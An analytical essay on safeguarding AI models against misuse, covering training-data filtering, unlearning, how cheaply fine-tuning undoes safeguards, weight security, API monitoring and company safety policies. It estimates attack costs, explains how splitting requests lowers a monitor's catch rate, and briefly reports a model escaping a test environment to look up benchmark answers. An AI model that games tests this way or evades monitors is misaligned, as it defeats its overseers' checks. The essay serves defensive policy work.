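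Defenders can also benefit from a powerful model without its weights becoming public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That gave them a head start of a few months. But attackers can still exploit a flaw after it is found, until users install a fix, and smaller organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to search for flaws.

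## Safeguards built into the weights themselves

A safeguard trained into the weights stays in every copy. Like slow hashing of passwords, it can make an attack take more work, but it can't stop an attacker who holds a copy. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove knowledge after the model has learned it, or train the model to resist later fine-tuning.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data is the safeguard that has lasted longest in tests. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

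### Leaving dangerous material out

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict the next token in a very large collection of text. If a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from that collection beforehand, the model has little chance to learn it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program then approved every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier could read the rest and decide which to delete. It used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, because the word search had already approved most of the documents.

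The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The milder version used the classifier in a short final phase, which reduced deletions from 9.4% of documents to 5%.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model did not see the choices side by side. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version, and showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading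 and common sense outside biology.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining lasted.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An attacker could exploit this by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

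The researchers point out that someone who can find a paper with a search engine can also read it, so the model may add little in such cases. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project. A capable model could read hundreds of papers, explain them to a novice and apply them to a particular problem, even if it had not been trained on any of them.

Filters can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text around a dangerous passage. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless test topic. They report that their largest models needed roughly 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level in medicine. But an attacker who has the missing texts can avoid most of that extra computing by training the model on them directly.

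### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is cheaper to try than filtering, because the developer can apply it to a finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, changes the activations that the model computes when it reads harmful text. In simplified form, training reduces this total:

loss = a × (change in activations on harmless text) + b × (similarity of old and new activations on harmful text)

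The first part preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second pushes the activations for harmful text in a new direction, which scrambles how the model processes that text. The constants a and b set the balance between these two aims.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering when nobody altered the weights. It also kept models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But it failed much sooner under hostile fine-tuning, and even additional training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. An attacker therefore doesn't need dangerous data to reverse it, and a business could reverse it by accident while adapting the model to its own work. The same training did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

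One explanation is that post-training adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Further training then only has to remove the wrapper, whereas a model pretrained on filtered data has to learn the subject for the first time.

Using both methods together gave the best results overall, because circuit breaking covered some of filtering's weaknesses. However, no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the missing information in the prompt.

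### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can also rehearse the attack during training. It simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how much harmful ability the attack brings back, and adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective. The aim is to find weights θ that reduce:

total = L(θ) + λ × H(A(θ))

Here L is the model's error on harmless tasks, A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, and H is the harmful ability of that altered model. The constant λ sets how much harmless performance the developer will give up for more resistance.

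The rehearsals take a lot of computation because the developer has to simulate an attack again and again as the weights change. They therefore have to be short, while a real attacker can train for longer or in a way the developer did not rehearse. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method of this kind because it was computationally demanding and delicate. In earlier tests, it had held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

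*Deep Ignorance* combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker disturbs the model's activations rather than its weights. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone. Before *Deep Ignorance*, attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping an attacker would have to correct it first. This slowed the attacks slightly at best. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false documents made them more familiar with the subject.

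### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In October 2026, researchers from AISI, SecureBio and several universities published a test of training-data filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and these models learn by guessing hidden letters in the strings. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave virus data out of training to reduce the risk that someone uses the model to design a dangerous virus.

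Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). They scored each model on how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. At 3 billion weights, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score on those proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged.

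The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Larger models therefore did not infer the missing biology from the remaining data.

The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses, which the averages do not show. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. For some other families, filtering made almost no measurable difference to predictions about mutations. The researchers call filtering moderately effective. Their tests measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

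Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Restoring its predictions about mutations took less than a third of that. The attack made the model worse on non-viral proteins, but by less than a tenth of what it gained on viral ones.

Fine-tuning restored part of the lost ability even without the missing data. The largest filtered model made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting viral mutations after fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. An unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered one remained behind.

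### Why facts are easier to filter than skills

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in few documents. A model can't easily infer the result of an obscure experiment, so deleting the papers that report it leaves a gap in its knowledge. The protein models fit this pattern because they needed data on a virus family to model its proteins well.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between what a model knows and how it tends to behave, which they call its propensities. Other teams had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. A model may need examples of abuse to recognise and refuse it, and it can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any rare facts.

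Hacking is also hard to filter, because much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, work out why it crashes and test a fix can use most of the same skills to exploit the flaw. Moonshot ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

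Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed that material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the material left in. Each test task was to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and the models had up to three attempts at it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for Moonshot's earlier model and a rival's.

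| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still have a model that succeeds on about four tasks in five.

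The result is not a direct test of filtering before pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal probably came too late to affect what K3 already knew. Filtering earlier might have had a larger effect, but removing most of the ability might also require removing much of the programming data that makes the model useful.

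### What it costs to undo a safeguard

An attacker has a reason to undo a safeguard if:

data + computing + skill < cost of the cheapest other way to get the same help

Computing is usually the smallest of the three costs on the left.

| Safeguard | Further training needed to undo it | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and similar methods | Usually several hundred steps or fewer | Negligible |
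| Filtering, language model with 6.9 billion weights | Up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | About $50 |
| Filtering, protein model with 3 billion weights | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* costs $50. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount their models withstood. Both descriptions fit an attack that progresses slowly and largely succeeds by the end. Filtering therefore raises the computing cost by orders of magnitude, but only from almost nothing to an estimated $50.

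Larger models cost more to attack. Computing per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same 305 million tokens would cost about 145 times as much, or $7,000, for a model with a trillion weights. The true figure could be higher, because the larger protein models also needed more tokens to recover, or lower for models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest do. Either way, it is far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in its worst-case tests.

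Data can cost much more. Another team spent over $200,000 producing the documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. O'Brien's team suggests that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that dangerous material may be harder to gather than the harmless stand-ins in their tests. A $20,000 data set would deter a lone user with $1,000, but not a criminal group with $100,000. For protein models, data adds little to the cost because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

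Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. This obstacle is probably shrinking, since AI coding agents can already write and run training code for biological tools. Attackers also don't need this skill once someone shares an altered copy of the model.

Filtering gives the most protection for material that is hard to collect. If the missing facts are in a few published papers, an attacker can read them or paste them into the prompt, so filtering adds little more than the time it takes to find the papers. Facts that are scattered across thousands of documents or known only to specialists are hard to learn another way, and the data needed to restore them to the model is also hard to assemble.

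Someone who wants more hacking ability than Kimi K3.1 Pro offers may not need to pay for fine-tuning, because they could download another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's own test. One developer's filter protects the public much less if a comparable open model has none.

### Tests before an irreversible release

The most informative test before release is to attack the model as an outsider would, including by fine-tuning it on harmful material. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list such worst-case tests as a research priority for open-weight models.

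The developer needs to test how dangerous the model becomes at different levels of attacker spending, because a safeguard that survives a $50 attack may fail at $5,000, and a single pass or fail result would hide that difference. The tests should also include prompts that supply the information the model is missing, because the attack that combined this with fine-tuning defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. Even then, an attacker may achieve more than the tests show.

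Developers can also stage a release by offering the model through an API first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model's hacking ability on July 23, which left Moonshot four days to act on it. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot set its deadline for publishing the weights 12 days after launch.

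Such short delays leave enough time to find obvious problems, but not necessarily subtle ones. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August, after the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Outsiders who test a model through an API can try jailbreaks and measure its abilities, but they can't fine-tune it unless the developer lets them, so they may miss the risks that begin when the weights are public.

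In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe, with restricted access as an option between open and closed. They also found no common standard for this decision, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

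*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) tries to supply such a standard. Zhipu and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed it. The framework covers only open models that approach or match the best closed ones in risky subjects, so that smaller projects don't face the same burden. It adapts an earlier framework that often assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model.

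The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A developer judges how close a model is to these lines by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues argue that the yellow lines should be set at a lower level of ability for open models. Classifiers and bans reduce some of the risk from a hosted model, so an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous in an open model.

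Moonshot instead aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, Moonshot can publish models with more hacking ability whenever closed models improve. A red line based on the harm itself would stay fixed, but a developer that respected it might have to stop publishing its best models while competitors continued.

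By its own account, the framework does not resolve every conflict between openness and safety. It also depends on developers choosing to follow it. Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, released before the framework, had safeguards that simple techniques could often get past.

### Protection for a stolen closed model

Filtering also gives some protection if someone steals a closed model, because the model never learned the filtered-out material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information in its prompt would then become an advantage for the provider, since a thief who took only the weights would not have the database.

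Some researchers are developing training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted customers. This protects the public version, but the complete version remains a target for theft and needs the strongest security.

The protection is weaker against the people most likely to steal a leading model. A group that can break into an AI developer and run a model with a trillion weights can probably also afford $7,000 of fine-tuning. Filtering could still slow the group down in a narrow subject such as weapons biology, where it may struggle to find the right data. Filtering would be much less of an obstacle to hacking, since that ability comes largely from the programming skill that developers want to keep.

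## How to divide effort between the two regimes

A developer has limited staff and computing power to divide between safeguarding its API and protecting its weights. The best split depends on who might misuse the model and what they could use instead.

### Three routes to the same help

Suppose an attacker wants help with a harmful task that a leading closed model could give. They can try to get it through the API, steal the weights, or download an open-weight model that is about as good at the task. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is:

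chance of misuse = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − S)(1 − O)

A is the chance of getting the help through the API despite its safeguards, S is the chance of getting it from stolen weights, and O is the chance of getting it from a comparable open model. The attacker fails only if every route fails, so the formula multiplies the three chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. They are not estimates of real risks.

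| Attacker | A | S | O | Chance of misuse | If A halves | If S halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, no comparable open model | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 24% | 14.5% | 22% |
| State, no comparable open model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 68% | 64% | 44% |
| Criminal group with a comparable open model | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 92.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| State with a comparable open model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.4% |

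Without a comparable open model, halving A reduces the criminal group's chance by 9.5 percentage points, and halving S reduces it by only 2. For the state, halving S is worth 24 points and halving A only 4. In general, lowering A reduces the total by:

(fall in A) × (1 − S) × (1 − O)

The same formula works for S with A and S swapped, so halving whichever is larger always helps more. A comparable open model doesn't change this, but when O is 0.9, either improvement helps only a tenth as much.

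The best split also depends on cost. In the state example, halving S does six times as much good as halving A, so money is better spent on weight security unless halving S costs more than six times as much. Nobody has published the real cost of halving either one, and RAND's higher security levels would slow research as well as cost money.

Password researchers found that effort is wasted in the "don't care" region, where a password is stronger than it needs to be against online guessing but too weak to survive offline cracking. A developer similarly wastes effort by strengthening its classifiers against people who can download an equally useful model. A closer analogy is a long password at a site that stores passwords in plaintext, because someone who has the file doesn't have to guess.

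Unlike the password thresholds, the point at which a safeguard becomes wasted effort depends on the attacker and the subject, and it changes over time. A classifier that blocks advice on finding software flaws could be useful against criminals but become nearly worthless within months, once a good open model comes out. The same classifier might still restrict access to a biology skill that no open model has.

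### When the routes are not independent

Independence means that an attacker's success on one route is unrelated to their chances on the other. That is unlikely, since a group with the skill to steal weights can probably find a jailbreak too. If every criminal group that could steal the weights could also get past the API's safeguards, the total in the first row would be 20% instead of 24%, and halving S would not lower it. If no group could do both, the total would be 25%. The range is wider for the state, from 60% to 80%.

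The routes also affect one another. Attackers practise jailbreaks on open models, which raises A. Companies distil closed models through the API and publish the results, which raises O. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as its API gets harder to misuse, so lowering A could raise S. If halving A in the first row also doubled S because more criminals turned to theft, the total would fall to 19% instead of 14.5%.

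The formula also counts any harmful help as misuse, whether it saves a fraudster a few hours or supplies a missing step in making a weapon. A developer therefore needs separate values of A, S and O for each dangerous ability.

### The case for API safeguards first

Most people who might misuse a model can't break into an AI developer, so the API is their only route to abilities that open models don't yet have. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, comes close to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

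The number of possible attackers strengthens the argument. With 1,000 criminal groups and five states, again invented numbers, and the chances in the first two rows of the table, halving A would prevent about 95 cases of misuse and halving S about 21. Weight security would prevent more harm only if one case involving a state did more than 75 times as much harm as one involving a criminal group. That is possible for some attacks on power grids or hospitals, but not for most fraud.

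API safeguards can also work without being very reliable if the harmful task takes many requests. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each request, a user who needs 100 requests has a 99.4% chance of being caught before finishing. The developer can then ban the user and report them to the police. But the splitting attacks that Brown and colleagues tested used at most 12 requests per question. Over 12 requests, the same monitor has only a 46% chance of catching the user, assuming it still has a 5% chance of catching each harmless-looking part.

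Some of these safeguards need much more computing than others. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers probably add less than 1% to the computing a model needs, while *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The count of attackers leaves out what happens if a thief publishes the weights. On average, 240 of the 1,000 criminal groups would get help if nobody published the weights. A 10% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them online, where every group can use them, raises the average to 316. The 76 extra cases cancel most of the 95 that the developer prevented by halving A. People who put API safeguards first therefore still need enough weight security to make a public leak very unlikely, even if they care only about criminals.

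### The case for weight security first

A single theft permanently removes the classifiers, logs and bans from the stolen copy. A thief can also take a model's weights months before the first customer opens an account. RAND's guide to weight security is based on this concern, and Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, wants the government to require better protection.

Holding a model back from customers doesn't rule out misuse. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that poor security could let bad actors steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them harmfully, even if the company never builds or deploys a dangerous model itself. Westover is arguing against rules that only block dangerous deployments, not for putting all effort into security. The point still applies to any developer that assumes an unreleased model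 is safe.

Better security at one company may only lead a thief to target another. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and a state has an independent 60% chance of stealing each one. The chance that it gets at least one is 84%. If one developer halves its risk, that chance falls to 72%. If the second does the same, it falls to 51%, a drop of 21 points compared with 12 for the first. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so an attacker can often choose among similar models.

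A leading state may also gain little from stealing a model, as Anthropic expected in 2025. Theft barely helps a state that has trained an equally good model or can use a comparable open one. This argument is weaker for a model that finds software flaws better than anything the state has.

Weight security deserves priority when a model has a dangerous ability that neither open models nor the models of less secure rivals can match. The most secure developer gains something by protecting its weights even if its closest competitors don't protect theirs, but much less than if they did.

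### The case for society's defences first

Open models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking. If that continues, a safeguard on a closed model keeps a given ability out of attackers' hands for a few months at most. Someone who accepts this might prefer to spend the money on defenses that help regardless of the attacker or model, such as fixing software, backing up hospital records and checking who orders dangerous biological materials.

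Clem Delangue of Hugging Face is close to this position and expects good defences to stop millions of attacks. Saxe is also close to it, and his title, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes the open model as the more urgent problem.

The formula can include these defences if the chance of misuse is multiplied by D, the chance that an attack succeeds once the attacker has the help:

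chance of harm = chance of misuse × D

With a comparable open model, the criminal group in the table has a 92.4% chance of getting help. If D is 0.5, the chance of harm is about 46%. Halving D cuts it to 23%, while halving A leaves it just under 46%.

But defences take time to build, and closed-model safeguards can provide some of that time. Suppose defenders fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If an open model catches up after two months, 64% of the original systems are still vulnerable. After four months, 41% are, and after seven months, 21%. A delay of a few months can make a large difference if defenders use it. But a seven-month delay doesn't help a hospital that can't install a fix until its next equipment upgrade in three years.

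The difficulty is greater in biology, because vaccines and laboratory controls take longer to improve than software. If defences there remove 1% of the remaining weakness each month, which is also an invented rate, 93% is left after seven months.

Developers of closed models also have some influence over how soon open models catch up. Controls against distillation limit the answers that other companies can train on, and weight security keeps models from being stolen and released. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason for slowing US development, which is that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. If this is right, O depends partly on what American companies do, and treating it as fixed understates the value of their safeguards.

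Once a capable open model exists, society's defences are the only protection left, so they need funding early enough for work to start before then. The safeguards on closed models are still worth keeping because they provide time for that work, particularly since a closed-model developer can control its own API but can't patch a hospital's computers.

### How safety policies connect the two

Many AI companies have published policies that require stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

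| What the policy includes | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Security for the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger stronger protection | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Naver, a South Korean company, is the exception on weight security. The last two rows matter because a company that halts deployment still has weights that a thief can take. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Magic and Nvidia had the reverse, and six companies had both. METR counted what the policies covered in December 2025, not how strict they were or whether the companies followed them.

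OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, can require security controls earlier than safeguards against misuse. When a model reaches the level OpenAI calls "High", the company needs security controls during development, but it needs the safeguards only before deployment. At "Critical", it also needs the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Starting security earlier makes sense, since customers can't misuse an unreleased model through an API but intruders can steal it.

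OpenAI applied these rules to Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported in August that OpenAI was pausing work on the model because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

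Three months later, people familiar with outside reviews rated OpenAI's security at or just below SL3. If that rating also applies to Astra, a leading state could probably get past the protection that the company's most dangerous class of model has had. Stronger refusals on the API would do little against that attacker.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without both safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it could otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. The company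 turned some measures, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not weaken its existing protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate section of recommendations for the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects to this split, arguing that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep people safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

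Anthropic's argument partly applies to weight security, because a thief can turn to a rival with similar models. But a company can still reduce the risk by acting alone. In the example of two developers, one company's improvement cut the chance of a successful theft from 84% to 72%.

Governments have begun to set rules as well. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached, which makes companies plan for that level of risk in advance.

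The EU code requires signatories to have both safeguards against misuse and security for the weights, but its security commitment exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption fits the three-route formula, since lowering S achieves little when O is high. Lowering A also achieves little in that case, but the code has no matching exemption for misuse safeguards. One practical reason for the difference is that a hosted chatbot is easier to use than a downloaded model, so its safeguards may stop impulsive users who would never set up a model themselves.

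### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several decisions that affected both regimes. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. And it had limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

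| Decision | Main route it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | S, for a model that doesn't exist yet | Theft of existing models |
| Pause on general release | A, for models not yet on sale | Theft of their weights, if training is finished |
| Limits on internal use | Misuse by staff, or by the model itself | Misuse of models already on sale |

Amodei's six-week delay applies to pretraining, and the length of the pause on releases depends on when the classifiers improve. Some coverage confused the two. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opened by describing the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

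*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), so skilled people and time are more likely than money to limit its security work.

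Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for something else. Outsiders can't easily tell, but evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are better placed to find out because they now have employee-like access at Anthropic.

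Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, expect the six-week delay to have little effect on when dangerous abilities arrive, mainly because research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median effect of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, and considers that slightly too low. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". Both views can be true if Amodei meant the date of Anthropic's next model and the forecasters meant the date when dangerous abilities first appear.

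The same forecasters expect more from another Anthropic commitment, to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models. Anthropic calls this an experiment. If the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but would apply repeatedly.

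In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their figures are not independent support for Lifland's. Both sets of figures also depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has yet been able to check.

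A delay of two or three days gives society almost no extra time to prepare. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model safer to build and harder to steal, which the forecasts don't measure. The six weeks would be worthwhile if the extra staff halved the chance of a successful theft, even if dangerous abilities arrived on the same date, but if the staff achieved nothing, even a longer delay would only postpone the same risk. Six weeks is very little time for the changes RAND recommends for defending against states, such as new hardware and isolated networks, so any early gains are more likely to come from fixing known gaps. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

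Amodei wants legislation to require this kind of decision. A government agency could block a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei is also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers the first approach because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

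Westover doubts that such a rule would work yet. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. A dangerous model could then get official approval. This problem seems smaller for weight security than for alignment, because testers can try to break into a network and see how far they get. But if they fail, that doesn't prove that a state would fail too.

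### An order of priorities

The best use of a developer's next hour or dollar depends on the attacker and on whether an open model already offers the same help.

| Attacker | No comparable open model | Comparable open model available |
|---|---|---|
| Lone user | API safeguards | Controls on materials, and protection for likely victims |
| Criminal group | API safeguards and account monitoring, then enough weight security to prevent a leak | Faster software fixes and better-defended networks |
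| Leading state | Weight security, ideally matched by rival developers | Protection for the state's likely targets |

A developer has to work on weight security before API safeguards, even where the safeguards would prevent more misuse. It should decide before pretraining whether it can protect the model it expects to get, because the risk of theft begins as soon as there are weights worth taking. SL3 is not enough for a model that could greatly improve a leading state's hacking. If the developer can't exceed SL3, delaying the training run protects against that theft, whereas delaying only the release leaves weights that can be stolen.

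Before release, the developer's priority moves to the API, starting with the abilities that would help the most people do serious harm and that no open model offers. Vetted access can let professionals keep working while the classifiers are still crude. For abilities that open models already have, the developer can loosen the classifiers to reduce false refusals, since a determined attacker could use an open model instead.

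Work on society's defences should start as soon as a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, and preferably before its public release. The benefit depends on whether defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up. For hacking, four to seven months is enough to find and fix many flaws, so giving defenders early access is very useful. If the lag shrinks to two months, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index of general ability, developers would have to give defenders access earlier or hold the model back for longer.

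Biology needs a different order. In June, Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the hacking risks that Mythos Preview had revealed. Defences against a new disease could take years to build, so a delay of a few months would not be enough. It is better to keep O low, which depends on the companies that publish weights. They can filter the most dangerous biology out of the training data, and withhold a model if tests show that an attacker could cheaply restore that knowledge.

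When an open model catches up with a closed model on one subject, the closed model's developer can relax its API safeguards on that subject and move the reviewers to newer dangers. It can't relax its weight security in the same way, because a thief who takes the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those that no open model has matched.
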